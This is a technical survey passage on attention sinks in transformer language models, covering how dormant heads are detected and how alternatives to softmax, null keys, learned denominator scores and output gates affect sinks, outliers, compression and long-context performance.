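The first-token attention score fits these models badly, as its thresholds show. To mark 15% of heads as inactive in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to set the threshold at 0.077 on MMLU, 0.265 on PIQA and 0.109 on WinoGrande. All three are below the 0.3 that Gu and colleagues use to count sinks, and 7.7% of a head's attention is too little to call a sink. The score also selected heads in different layers for different benchmarks. On MMLU it marked mostly late layers, including over 60% of the heads in layer 23, while on PIQA it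 marked many early ones, including over half of layer 3. With the relative output norm, the thresholds stayed between 0.435 and 0.473, and the selected heads were distributed similarly across the layers on all three benchmarks.

Prompt length probably contributes to the problem, since a fixed sink score gives the sink a smaller share of the attention in a longer text. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fed OLMo-2 three web texts of at least 512 tokens and found that fewer heads passed the threshold for first-token attention as each text grew. The number of heads with small outputs fluctuated at first and then settled.

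Guo and colleagues found a second sink in the original OLMo-7B, where the first token and the first delimiter share the attention, even when the words are in random order. They suggest that delimiters become sinks in models trained on little code, because punctuation carries more meaning in code than in prose. Llama 3.1, whose only sink on prose is the first token, was trained on about 2.6 trillion tokens of code, compared with at most 0.16 trillion for Llama 2, which has two sinks. OLMo fits this explanation less well, because code made up 14% of its training corpus (411 billion of about three trillion tokens), not far below the 17% for Llama 3.1.

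The same problem is easier to see in the Qwen2.5 models. Qwen2.5-14B uses the first token as its sink, and using attention to the first token as the score identified 11.0% of its heads as removable on MMLU, more than any other score did. Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token as its sink, and the same score identified 1.3% of its heads as removable.

These failures therefore count against one way of detecting sinks more than against the idea that sinks are an off state. A fairer test would add up the attention to all of a model's sinks. The entropy score is a partial substitute because it detects attention concentrated on any few tokens, but it can't distinguish a head that attends to two sinks from one that attends to two useful words.

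Llama-3.1-8B is a better test because its sink is the first token. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used each score to select about 10% of its heads on ordinary web text. Fewer than one in five of the heads with the strongest first-token attention were also among those with the smallest outputs, with or without the adjustment for layers. Chance would give about one in ten. Strong attention to the first token is therefore a poor guide to which heads have the smallest outputs, even in a model where that token is the sink. One likely reason is that so many heads in this model have strong sinks that small differences in attention decide which ones are in the top 10%. The length of the sink's value vector, which differs between heads, may then affect output size more than those differences in attention do.

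### What the removable heads have in common

Small outputs identify removable heads better than sinks do, but they are small only relative to the layer's average. With thresholds near 0.45, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues marked heads in OLMo-2 whose outputs were up to almost half that average. They could remove 19.5% of the model's heads on MMLU, more than the 15% those thresholds select, so some of the removed heads must have been writing a fair amount. The model could do without them, perhaps because other heads wrote something similar or because the question didn't depend on their contribution. Inactivity in this sense is therefore weaker evidence for a no-op than it sounds.

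However, 12% is far below the share of heads that have sinks, which was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model even at Barbero and colleagues' strict threshold. Under the no-op hypothesis, we would expect such a low figure if most heads are dormant at most positions but few are dormant at all of them. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues removed each selected head at every position of a prompt of about 3,000 tokens, and a head that switches on for apostrophes or repeated phrases would probably be active somewhere in a text that long. They also removed many heads at once, so small losses could add up.

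We would equally expect this result if many sinks wrote constants that the model relies on. Removing a head's output only at the positions where it attends mostly to the sink could separate the two explanations. This should do little harm if the heads are off at those positions, however important they are elsewhere, but it would still damage the model if their sinks write something useful.

The average of 12% also does not show how often heads switch between inactive and active. The same heads could be removable for almost every question, in which case many of them might be useless. The three growing texts provide some evidence of switching in OLMo-2, since the set of inactive heads changed as each text got longer. All the tests also involve multiple-choice questions that the model answers in a single pass. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues warn that removing heads could do more harm during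 text generation, because one wrongly removed head can affect every later word.

### How far a few heads can represent the rest

The hand-picked heads establish that switching happens in trained language models, but not how common it is. The evidence for the Llama 2 head includes the effect of removing it, both on inputs where it is active and on inputs where it is dormant. Guo and colleagues say that many heads behave similarly, but they present three out of 1,024, and chose the main one because it was easy to interpret. Heads with no recognisable condition for switching on are less likely to appear in a paper, whether they respond to something obscure or to nothing at all.

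The choice of layer may also matter, since all three heads are in layer 16, halfway up the model. Barbero and colleagues found that in the Llama 3.1 models, sinks are weaker in the middle layers than in the others. If Llama 2 is similar, layer 16 is a good place to find heads that switch on, but how often they do so there may not be typical of the whole model. The same measurements suggest that heads in the 8-billion-parameter model are considerably more active than those in the larger ones, so examples from small models may not carry over to large ones.

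The induction heads are broader evidence, because they form a recognisable class that Li examined in three models. But researchers already knew how to activate them. If a head with an unknown function keeps attending to the sink through a thousand texts, it may have no use, or the texts may not have contained what it responds to.

Li also tried to predict which heads matter most when removed, and tested the predictions dozens of times on held-out heads. The predictors included average attention to BOS, how spread out the attention was, and several properties of the query and key matrices. In all three models, the predictions explained almost none of the variation between heads. The predictors described where heads attend but left out their value vectors and outputs, which best identified removable heads in experiments by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues.

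## Experiments that remove the sum-to-one constraint

If heads form sinks because their attention weights must sum to one, a model whose weights can sum to less than one should not form them. Researchers test this by replacing softmax with another function, training the model from scratch and counting its sinks. ReLU attention removed the sinks from the toy models of Ran-Milo and of Guo and colleagues, but both tasks were designed to require a no-op at many positions, so language models trained on ordinary text are a fairer test.

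### Five replacements for softmax

Miller proposed adding 1 to softmax's denominator, which gives a function called softmax1:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{1 + \sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The ratio between any two tokens' weights is the same as under softmax. The added 1 serves as a null sink, so the weights of the real tokens always add up to less than one.

Clipped softmax, from Bondarenko and colleagues, stretches the weights that softmax produces and then cuts off the ends:

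$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta - \gamma)\,A^{\text{softmax}}_{ij} + \gamma,\; 0,\; 1\big)$$

Here $\zeta$ is at least 1 and $\gamma$ is at most 0, and the clip function sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With $\zeta = 1$ and $\gamma = -0.03$, every softmax weight below about 2.9% becomes exactly zero.

Sigmoid attention gives each token a weight of $1/(1+e^{-s_{ij}})$. ReLU attention gives it $\mathrm{ReLU}(s_{ij})$, which some versions divide by the number of tokens in view.

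The fifth replacement is the subject of Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(e^{s_{ij}} - 1)}{\sum_k \lvert e^{s_{ik}} - 1\rvert}$$

A token with a negative score gets a weight of zero but still adds to the denominator, so any negative score makes the weights sum to less than one.

Suppose a head computes scores of −4, −5 and −6 for three tokens, none of which matches its query. The table compares the total weight the head gives these tokens with the total for the scores in the original three-token example, which were 2, 0 and 1. The clipped softmax figures use the settings above, and the ReLU figures leave out the division.

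| Function | Possible totals | Total for −4, −5, −6 | Total for 2, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Exactly 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Softmax1 | Between 0 and 1 | 0.027 | 0.92 |
| Clipped softmax | 0 to 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Sigmoid | Between 0 and the number of tokens | 0.027 | 2.11 |
| ReLU | 0 or more, with no upper limit | 0 | 3 |
| Softpick | 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 |

The low scores hardly affect clipped softmax, because it works on softmax's output, which depends only on the differences between scores. But a head can still output zero by spreading its attention evenly over 35 or more tokens, which puts every weight below the cut-off.

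### Exact zeros and fixed totals

Bondarenko and colleagues designed clipped softmax so that a head can give a token an attention weight of exactly zero. With ordinary softmax, a head can only get closer to zero by widening the gaps between its scores, which they blame for outliers. A clipped weight sends back no gradient, so training stops widening the gap.

They trained three small models with each function: BERT-base and OPT-125M, a causal language model, on books and Wikipedia, and the image transformer ViT-S/16 on ImageNet. They measured outliers in the output of the attention blocks rather than counting sinks. Kurtosis, one of their measures, describes how extreme the largest values are compared with the rest, and is about 3 for a bell curve. Each pair in the table lists softmax first and clipped softmax second. Quality is perplexity for BERT and OPT (lower is better) and accuracy for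 ViT.

| Model | Quality | Largest value | Kurtosis | Quality in 8-bit form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 4.49, 4.39 | 735, 21.5 | 3,076, 80 | 1,294, 4.52 |
| OPT-125M | 15.84, 16.29 | 340, 63.2 | 1,778, 19,728 | 21.18, 37.20 |
| ViT-S/16 | 80.75%, 80.89% | 359, 73.7 | 1,018, 22.9 | 69.24%, 79.77% |

Clipped softmax worked well in BERT and ViT. In OPT, it reduced the largest activation, but kurtosis rose elevenfold and predictions got worse, especially after quantization to 8 bits.

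The settings that worked in BERT suggest that heads switched off by spreading their attention evenly. Clipping only the top of the range, with $\zeta = 1.03$, left the largest value at 741. Clipping at zero with $\gamma = -0.003$ barely lowered it, to 688, while $\gamma = -0.03$ brought it down to 20. The training texts had 128 tokens, so evenly spread attention gives each token 0.78%. That share is above the 0.3% cut-off for $\gamma = -0.003$ and well below the 2.9% cut-off for $\gamma = -0.03$, so only the second setting let a head output zero by spreading its attention evenly. In a further test on texts of 32 to 256 tokens, Bondarenko and colleagues found that the best cut-off was roughly two to four times the even share at every length.

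This may also explain the failure in OPT, for which they have no explanation. In BERT and ViT, every query sees all the tokens. Under OPT's causal mask, a position near the start sees only a few, so an even share of its attention is too large to clip. A head would still need a sink for those positions. This explanation is speculative and doesn't account for the size of the increase in kurtosis.

In the attention maps that Bondarenko and colleagues plotted for BERT with clipped softmax, heads still perform full and partial no-ops, but the outliers are gone. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the cause of outliers than about the cause of sinks.

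An experiment by Zuhri and colleagues comes closer to separating the effect of allowing weights of exactly zero from the effect of letting the weights sum to something other than one. In a 340-million-parameter model, they discarded every token with a negative score and applied softmax to the rest. A head could then give any individual token zero weight, but the remaining weights still summed to one. Sinks persisted, as expected from Ran-Milo's proof, which also covers functions of this kind.

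The experiment is imperfect because a head whose scores were all negative could in principle output nothing. But negative scores receive no gradient in this design, and Zuhri and colleagues suspect that some heads got stuck in that state, which would make it a poor substitute for a sink. The model also performed clearly worse than softmax, with 29.1% accuracy compared with 36.4% on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

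### Adding one to the denominator

Miller declared himself "99.44% sure" that softmax1 would get rid of the outliers. He also objected to clipped softmax because clipped weights stop learning.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, tested softmax1 in GPT-2-style models with 60 million to 1.4 billion parameters and a Llama-2-style model with 130 million, all trained on C4, a large collection of web text. They trained some of the models with OrthoAdam, a new optimizer (the procedure that uses gradients to update a model's weights). For every query in every head, they checked whether the first token received more attention than any other. The table shows how often it did.

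| Model | Softmax | Softmax1 | Softmax with OrthoAdam | Softmax1 with OrthoAdam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 60M | 48.9% | 2.1% | 36.5% | 1.9% |
| GPT-2, 130M | 52.7% | 2.4% | 42.4% | 1.9% |
| GPT-2, 350M | 57.9% | not tested | not tested | 2.1% |
| GPT-2, 1.4B | 64.8% | not tested | not tested | 3.3% |
| Llama 2, 130M | 10.5% | 1.6% | 10.3% | 1.7% |

Kaul and colleagues' headline result is a fall from 65% to 3.3% in their largest model. Their abstract describes these figures as the proportion of attention on the first token, but they are the shares in the table. The largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, used both softmax1 and a new optimizer, OrthoAdam. When they tested the two changes separately in smaller models, OrthoAdam had a much weaker effect than softmax1, so softmax1 probably accounts for most of the fall in the large model too. They also measured attention directly in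 the 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model, where softmax1 alone cut the first token's share from 46% to 4%.

Softmax1 can make every attention weight small, which would push a sink below a fixed threshold such as 0.3 even if the first token still had the largest weight. Counting how often the first token has the largest weight avoids this problem, because shrinking all the weights by the same factor doesn't change which one is largest. The fall in the table therefore shows that heads shifted attention away from the first token relative to other tokens, and not only that they attended less overall.

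However, the count would miss a sink at any other position. Gu and colleagues note that Xiao and colleagues had also tried softmax1 and found that sinks might appear at other early tokens instead. The null sink in softmax1 always has a score of zero, so a head can switch off only by making all its other scores very negative, especially when the text is long, and raising the score of one real token might still be easier.

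In the 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model, softmax1 reduced outliers mainly at the first token, where average kurtosis fell from 515 to 175. At the other positions, it stayed at about 140. Kaul and colleagues trace the remaining outliers to the Adam optimizer, and models trained with both softmax1 and OrthoAdam had far fewer. Miller's prediction was therefore only partly right, and attention sinks can't be the only source of outliers.

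Kaul and colleagues also tested why the sink is at the first position. They trained a softmax model in which every query could attend to all of the first ten tokens. One of the ten still dominated attention, but it was equally likely to be any of them. This suggests that softmax causes the sink and the causal mask determines its position.

### Removing normalization and restoring it

Gu and colleagues ran the most informative control, training sigmoid models with and without normalization, the step that divides the weights by their sum. If sinks disappeared because of the sigmoid's shape, they should not return when normalization is restored.

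Their main models were small versions of LLaMA with about 60 million parameters, trained on 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. They counted heads with a sink at their usual threshold of 0.3. For attention without normalization, they divided the weights by their sum for the measurement only. As in the count that Kaul and colleagues used, a head with a sink was therefore counted even if all its weights were small.

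| Attention | Parameters | Normalized | Heads with a sink | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 60M | Yes | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | 60M | No | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid | 60M | Yes | 30.24% | 3.74 |
| ELU plus one | 60M | No | 0.80% | 3.69 |
| Softmax | 1B | Yes | 45.11% | 3.07 |
| Sigmoid | 1B | No | 2.46% | 3.10 |

Gu and colleagues also tried ELU plus one, which equals $e^s$ for negative scores and $s + 1$ for positive ones. Like the sigmoid, it produced almost no sinks without normalization. When the sinks disappeared, so did the enormous entries in the first token's residual stream vector. With normalization, sigmoid attention formed more sinks than softmax did.

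Sinks can also disappear because a model has trained badly. When Gu and colleagues used a very high weight decay with softmax, the share of heads with a sink fell to 0.01%, but the loss rose to 5.24. Bad training doesn't explain the lack of sinks in the sigmoid model, which had a slightly lower loss than the softmax one. The sigmoid model also stayed almost free of sinks under six combinations of learning rate and weight decay, with shares between 0.18% and 0.81%.

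Other experiments in the same series suggest that sinks can form even when the weights don't add up to exactly one. Gu and colleagues replaced the sum in the denominator with $\left(\sum_k a_k^p\right)^{1/p}$, where $a_k$ is a token's weight before normalization. For $p$ other than 1, the weights no longer add up to one, but for a fixed number of tokens they still can't all approach zero. With sigmoid weights, the first token still developed enormous entries. With softmax and $p$ below 1, these entries were smaller but still present. Gu and colleagues used the entries as a substitute for counting sinks in these models, so the evidence is indirect. It fits Ran-Milo's proof, which requires only that the total stay above some fixed amount.

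### Heads that switch off without a sink

Under Softpick, a head can give every token a weight of exactly zero, so researchers can see directly that it is off. In softmax models, they have to infer this from the head's sink and its small output.

Zuhri and colleagues trained Llama-style models with softmax and Softpick, using 52 billion tokens of text for the 340-million-parameter models and 104 billion for the 1.8-billion-parameter models. They used the same measure of sinks as Gu and colleagues, on 1,000 texts. At a threshold of 0.3, 63.4% of heads in the small softmax model had a sink, compared with 15.0% in the large one. At 0.2, the large softmax model's share was 41.7%. In both Softpick models, the share was 0% at both thresholds.

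These zeros are less striking than they look, because Zuhri and colleagues calculated them without dividing the weights by their total. A head that gave the first token a weight of 0.1 and every other token nothing would not count as having a sink. Still, such a head would add little to the residual stream, and the attention maps they plotted show no sign of a sink.

In the maps for the small softmax model, head 4 of layer 10 had a strong sink on all three sample texts. The head with the same number in the Softpick model gave every token zero weight on one text and attended to a few specific tokens on the other two. Zuhri and colleagues see this as a clearer version of the dormant heads that Guo and colleagues described. But the two models were trained separately, so heads with the same number may not do the same job. The comparison shows that a Softpick model has heads that switch off, but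 it doesn't show that any particular softmax head was performing a no-op.

On ten sample texts, 99.3% of the small Softpick model's attention weights were exactly zero, as were 95.6% of the large model's. These percentages don't measure how often heads were off, because a head that attends to one token out of 200 is active even though 99.5% of its weights are zero. A more direct measure would be the share of positions at which a head's weights are all zero.

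### Gradients, scale and competition between tokens

Besides changing the total attention weight, replacing softmax affects the size of the output, how the scores change during training and whether tokens compete for attention. Any of these could affect sinks.

Output size matters. In one experiment, Gu and colleagues kept softmax but multiplied its weights by a constant, so that they added up to a fixed number other than one. A model can undo this by rescaling its value vectors, so it can still compute the same functions.

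| Fixed total | Heads with a sink | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29.10% | 3.72 |
| 1 | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| 0.2 | 9.41% | 3.72 |
| 0.1 | 3.59% | 3.76 |

The last model had an eighth as many sinks as the first, although its heads were no more able to do nothing. Gu and colleagues show that multiplying the weights in this way is equivalent to changing the model's starting values and training settings. Lowering the learning rate had a similar effect. A softmax model trained at a quarter of the usual rate for four times as many steps had sinks in 6.3% of its heads and a lower loss of 3.67. The number of sinks therefore depends partly on how a model is trained, even if softmax makes them possible.

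Output size can't easily explain the results for sigmoid attention, though. A sigmoid head with scores near zero gives each token a weight of about ½, so its weights sum to about 1,024 for a text of 2,048 tokens. If the trend in the table continued, such a large output would produce more sinks, but the sigmoid models had almost none.

Competition between tokens is harder to separate from the constraint. Under softmax, a change in one token's score affects the weight of every other token $j \neq k$:

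$$\frac{\partial A_{ij}}{\partial s_{ik}} = -A_{ij}A_{ik}$$

Under softmax attention, lowering an irrelevant token's score raises the weights of all the others. Under sigmoid attention without normalization, each weight depends only on its own token's score, so training can lower each one independently. The sinks might have disappeared because each token's score stopped affecting the other tokens' weights or because the weights no longer had to sum to one, and the sigmoid experiments changed both at once.

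Softmax1 helps isolate the effect of the constraint, because its derivative has the same formula as softmax's. Real tokens still compete with each other, except that some of the weight can go to the 1 added to the denominator. The output also starts at nearly the same size, since 100 tokens with scores of zero receive a total weight of 0.99. Despite these similarities, the first token's dominance disappeared. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to changing the constraint alone, although Kaul and colleagues tested softmax1 without the new optimizer only in models of up to 130 million parameters.

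### Why the disappearance of sinks doesn't prove a no-op

The results from the normalized sigmoid and softmax1 models are together strong evidence that sinks depend on normalization, but much weaker evidence about what the heads were using the sinks for. Barbero and colleagues argue that a head attends to the first token to limit how much other tokens mix. Such a head needs to keep its weight on those other tokens low, which it can do without a sink under softmax1 or sigmoid attention. The over-mixing account and the no-op hypothesis therefore predict the same result.

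The two explanations might differ in how a head's total attention weight changes with the length of the text. The total should fall as the text gets longer if heads mainly limit mixing between tokens, but not if they switch off because their function doesn't apply. This would be easy to measure with attention functions whose weights don't have to sum to one.

The experiments also give evidence on whether some sinks add something useful. With softmax1 or sigmoid attention, a head can still give the first token a large weight in order to add the same vector at every position, but very few heads did. So these small models, at least, didn't need sinks to supply constant vectors, though they may have obtained them another way, such as from a feed-forward block.

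However, a retrained model can show only that sinks are avoidable. An ordinary softmax model may still depend on what its sinks add to the heads' output. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found this dependence in the Llama model when they shrank the first token's value vectors.

### Whether models without sinks predict worse

At small sizes, models without sinks predict about as well as softmax models. Kaul and colleagues' softmax1 models had the same perplexity as their softmax models or slightly lower, such as 13.3 instead of 13.4 at 1.4 billion parameters. Gu and colleagues found that sigmoid attention was slightly better than softmax at 60 million parameters and slightly worse at 1 billion, where its perplexity was about 3% higher. They also trained both 1-billion-parameter models further on conversations, and sigmoid attention caused no instability.

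Softpick's training loss was only 0.004 higher than softmax's at 340 million parameters, but 0.12 higher at 1.8 billion, which corresponds to about 13% higher perplexity. The larger Softpick model was also less accurate than the softmax model on all four benchmarks that Zuhri and colleagues used.

| Test | Softmax, 340M | Softpick, 340M | Softmax, 1.8B | Softpick, 1.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 60.4% | 61.1% | 72.7% | 68.6% |
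| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 36.3% | 36.2% | 49.4% | 43.5% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 67.0% | 66.6% | 73.8% | 71.3% |
| SciQ (science questions) | 83.2% | 83.6% | 90.1% | 87.0% |

The lack of sinks probably doesn't explain the harm from Softpick. The small softmax model had far more heads with sinks than the large one, so if sinks were essential, Softpick should have done more harm at the small size.

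Zuhri and colleagues suspect that Softpick's denominator weakens attention in long texts, because every token a head rejects can add as much as 1 to it. Suppose one token has a score of 5 and 1,000 others have scores of −10. Softmax gives the relevant token more than 99.9% of the attention, while Softpick gives it a weight of 0.13. A head that looks up one distant word would then produce only a weak signal. When tested on finding a passkey hidden in a long text, the small Softpick model succeeded 91% of the time at about 2,000 tokens, compared with 97% for softmax, although Softpick did slightly better at about 3,000. Multiplying the scores by a learned number and the logarithm of the text's length didn't solve the problem. Zuhri and colleagues used the same training settings for both functions, so settings better suited to Softpick might narrow the gap.

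Removing sinks and outliers makes compression much easier. When Kaul and colleagues stored the weights of their 1.4-billion-parameter models in 4 bits, perplexity rose from 13.4 to 3,578 in the ordinary model but only from 13.3 to 13.6 in the one with softmax1 and OrthoAdam. The small Softpick model also degraded less than its softmax counterpart at 2 and 3 bits.

The largest of these models has 1.8 billion parameters, and none was trained on texts longer than 4,096 tokens. If sinks help to limit mixing, they should matter most in deep models that process long texts. The good results for softmax1 and sigmoid attention therefore don't rule out that either would hurt performance in models the size of Llama 3.1 405B, where most heads have strong sinks.

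## Models given an explicit way to switch a head off

Replacing softmax changes more than the sum-to-one constraint, so a narrower test keeps softmax and gives each head an extra option that adds nothing to its output. If heads attend to the first token because unused attention has to go somewhere, that attention should move to the new option. Developers have tried an extra key whose value vector is zero, a learned number added to softmax's denominator, and a gate that scales the head's output. The last two now appear in large released models.

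### An extra key with a zero value vector

Gu and colleagues gave every head of a 60-million-parameter model one extra key, which every query can attend to. No token produces this key. Training adjusts it directly, and its value vector stays fixed at zero. If $s_{i*}$ is the score that position $i$ gives the extra key, the head's output is

$$o_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}} v_j}{e^{s_{i*}} + \sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

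They compared this model with an ordinary one and with three other variants, again counting a head as having a sink if its average weight exceeded 0.3.

| Addition to the model | Heads with a sink on the addition | Heads with a sink on the first token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| A learned token at the start of every text | 74.12% | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| A learned key and a learned value vector | 72.76% | 0.04% | 3.72 |
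| A learned key with a value vector of zero | 73.34% | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| A learned vector added to each head's output | – | 17.53% | 3.73 |

The sink moved entirely from the first token to the zero-value key, as the no-op hypothesis predicts. Adding a learned vector to the output without an extra key had almost no effect. These heads therefore seem to need somewhere to put attention more than a constant to add to the output.

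The share of heads with a sink also rose from 18% to 73%. An ordinary first token becomes a null token only through training, and this may not have happened for many heads in the ordinary model. But the loss fell by only 0.01, so the additional sinks helped little.

Gu and colleagues then fixed the extra key's value vector at other lengths. In this table the vector has a single non-zero entry.

| Length of the fixed value vector | Heads with a sink on the extra key | Heads with a sink on the first token |
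|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.34% | 0.00% |
| 1 | 70.03% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 44.43% | 3.71% |
| 20 | 1.51% | 25.88% |

With a vector spread evenly over all its entries, the share on the extra key fell even faster, to 28% at length 5 and zero at length 20. Training moved the sink back to the first token, although a head could in principle have neutralized the vector, because its output projection can ignore one of the 96 directions available to a value vector.

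The over-mixing account can't easily explain this result on its own, since a fixed value vector limits mixing whatever its length. Yet heads stopped attending to the key once doing so produced a large update. This suggests that, at least in these small models, a sink has to contribute little as well as carry no information. The loss stayed between 3.71 and 3.73 throughout, so making the model build its own null token barely raised the loss.

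### A learned score in softmax's denominator

An extra key with a zero value vector affects the output only through its score. A simpler design replaces that score with one learned number $b$ for each head, which is the same for every query:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Softmax1 is the special case $b = 0$. As with a null sink, the result is ordinary softmax attention multiplied by a gate. If $Z_i$ is the sum of the exponentials over real tokens, then

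$$o_i = \frac{Z_i}{Z_i + e^{b}} \sum_j \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{Z_i}\, v_j = \sigma(\ln Z_i - b) \sum_j A^{\text{softmax}}_{ij} v_j$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and $\ln Z_i$ is the logsumexp of the scores, a smooth version of their maximum. Scores of 2, 0 and 1 have a logsumexp of 2.41, which gives a gate value of 0.60 when $b$ is 2. Scores of −4, −5 and −6 have a logsumexp of −3.59, which nearly closes the gate, at 0.004, for the same $b$.

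OpenAI uses this design in two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the learned term lets a head "pay no attention to any tokens". The larger model has 36 layers of 64 heads, so these terms account for 2,304 of its 117 billion parameters. OpenAI doesn't report how the models would perform without these terms.

The learned score also suits these models because it is available at every position. Their layers alternate between attention to the whole text and attention to a window of 128 tokens. In the windowed layers, later positions can't attend to the first token, so it can't serve as their sink. When Gu and colleagues trained models with windowed attention, heads didn't use the earliest token in each window as a substitute, and small windows prevented sinks from forming.

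However, $b$ doesn't change with the length of the text. If all real tokens score zero, a $b$ of about 9.4 removes 99% of a head's attention over 128 tokens, but only about 9% over 131,072 tokens, the longest text gpt-oss can process.

Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, classify DeepSeek-V4 as using a learned score too. DeepSeek (2026) released it in two sizes, with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, and both can process a million tokens. Fu and colleagues also point out that writing the learned score as a gate lets software run an existing fast implementation of ordinary softmax attention, which already computes the logsumexp, and apply the gate afterwards.

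### Output gates computed from the input

A head can also have a gate that doesn't depend on its attention scores. Bondarenko and colleagues had tried one in 2023, and Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested the idea at a much larger scale. Their gate multiplies the head's output at position $i$:

$$o'_i = \sigma(W_g x_i) \odot o_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the rescaled residual stream vector at that position, $W_g$ is a learned matrix, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. In a simpler version, each head has a single gate value that scales its whole output. A value near zero switches the head off, whatever its attention weights are.

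Qiu and colleagues compared five positions for the gate in a 15-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained on 400 billion tokens. In this kind of model, each feed-forward block consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few for each token. The table gives perplexity on held-out text and accuracy on MMLU.

| What the gate multiplies | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
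| Nothing (no gate) | 6.026 | 58.8% |
| Each head's output | 5.761 | 60.8% |
| Value vectors | 5.820 | 59.2% |
| Keys | 6.016 | 59.2% |
| Queries | 5.981 | 58.7% |
| The block's output, after the output projection | 6.017 | 59.4% |

The extra parameters don't explain the improvement. Giving each head a single gate value added only 1.6 million parameters and lowered perplexity to 5.792, while adding experts with 400 million parameters instead lowered it only to 5.964.

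Gating each head's output also nearly eliminated the sink. Averaged across layers, the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. The largest entries in the residual stream shrank from about 1,053 to 94.

Smaller models without mixture-of-experts layers also improved, but by less. Qiu and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 3.5 trillion tokens and narrowed the gated model's feed-forward blocks to keep the parameter counts equal. The gate lowered perplexity from 6.180 to 6.130.

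Most of the researchers behind this work are on the Alibaba team that develops the Qwen models. Fu and colleagues list Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 as models with gated attention, while Qwen3 still used ordinary softmax attention. Qwen3-Next uses a separate gate value for each entry of a head's output. Besides the gates, it differs from an ordinary transformer in having layers with linear attention, which doesn't use softmax and takes less compute.

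### Only a gate that can close removes the sink

If the gate replaces the sink by acting as an off switch, it should do so only when it can switch a head off at one position and leave it on at another. This prediction can be checked because Qiu and colleagues trained several restricted versions of the gate in the 15-billion-parameter model.

| Gate | Restriction | Average gate value | Attention to the first token | Perplexity |
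|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| On the output, one value per entry | None | 0.116 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| On the output, one value per head | None | 0.172 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | Can't switch off one head alone | 0.271 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors | Can't depend on the query | 0.221 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| On the output, with fixed values | Can't depend on the input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
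| On the output, limited to between 0.5 and 1 | Can't close | 0.653 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The gate that can't fall below 0.5 is the most informative. It has nearly the same form as the unrestricted gate and responds to the same input, but a head can't use it to output nothing. With this gate, the sink stayed almost as strong as in the ordinary model.

The partial reductions also fit the hypothesis. A gate on the value vectors can silence a token only for every query at once, including queries that could use it. Keeping most value vectors small has the same drawback. Qiu and colleagues write that neither this gate nor the shared one reduces attention to the first token, but in their own figures it drops by more than a third with either gate. A related design, value-state gated attention, computes the gate from the value vectors.

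The gate on the value vectors also reduced the largest entries in the residual stream to 125, while attention to the first token remained at 29.7%. A sink can therefore exist without enormous entries, although sinks in ordinary models usually depend on them.

### Gated models in longer texts

The gate made more difference on texts longer than those used in training. Qiu and colleagues took the 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and trained them further on texts of 32,000 tokens. They then extended the models to 128,000 tokens without further training, using YaRN, which rescales the rotations that encode position in queries and keys. The table gives scores on RULER, a benchmark for finding and using information in long texts.

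| Length of text | Ordinary, before YaRN | Gated, before YaRN | Ordinary, after YaRN | Gated, after YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 88.9 | 90.6 | 82.9 | 88.1 |
| 32,000 | 79.5 | 79.8 | 37.9 | 72.9 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 37.5 | 66.6 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 31.7 | 58.8 |

Before the extension, the two models performed almost equally at 32,000 tokens, so sinks did little harm at lengths the models had trained on. After the extension, the ordinary model's score at that length fell by more than half, while the gated model's fell by only 7 points.

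Qiu and colleagues suggest that YaRN disrupts the scores the sink depends on. An ordinary head is off only if the first token's score exceeds the others by enough, and YaRN alters all those scores by changing the rotations. A gate computed from the residual stream doesn't use the rotations. This explanation fits the no-op hypothesis, because heads that no longer switch off properly would add unwanted updates throughout the text, but they didn't measure whether this happened.

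### Reading sinks as a mixture of experts

Fu and colleagues argue that ordinary attention, attention with a learned score, and gated attention all work like a mixture of experts. Each head is an expert, and its gate sets how much it contributes at each position. In a gated model, the gate value is explicit. In the other two designs, it is one minus the attention weight on the sink, if the sink contributes nothing.

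They measure how much a model uses a head by averaging its gate value $G$ over all tokens in a batch:

$$\mathrm{Imp}_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} G_t^{(h)}$$

A head that gives the sink an average of 95% of its attention has a score of 0.05. Dividing the standard deviation of a layer's scores by their mean measures how unevenly the layer uses its heads.

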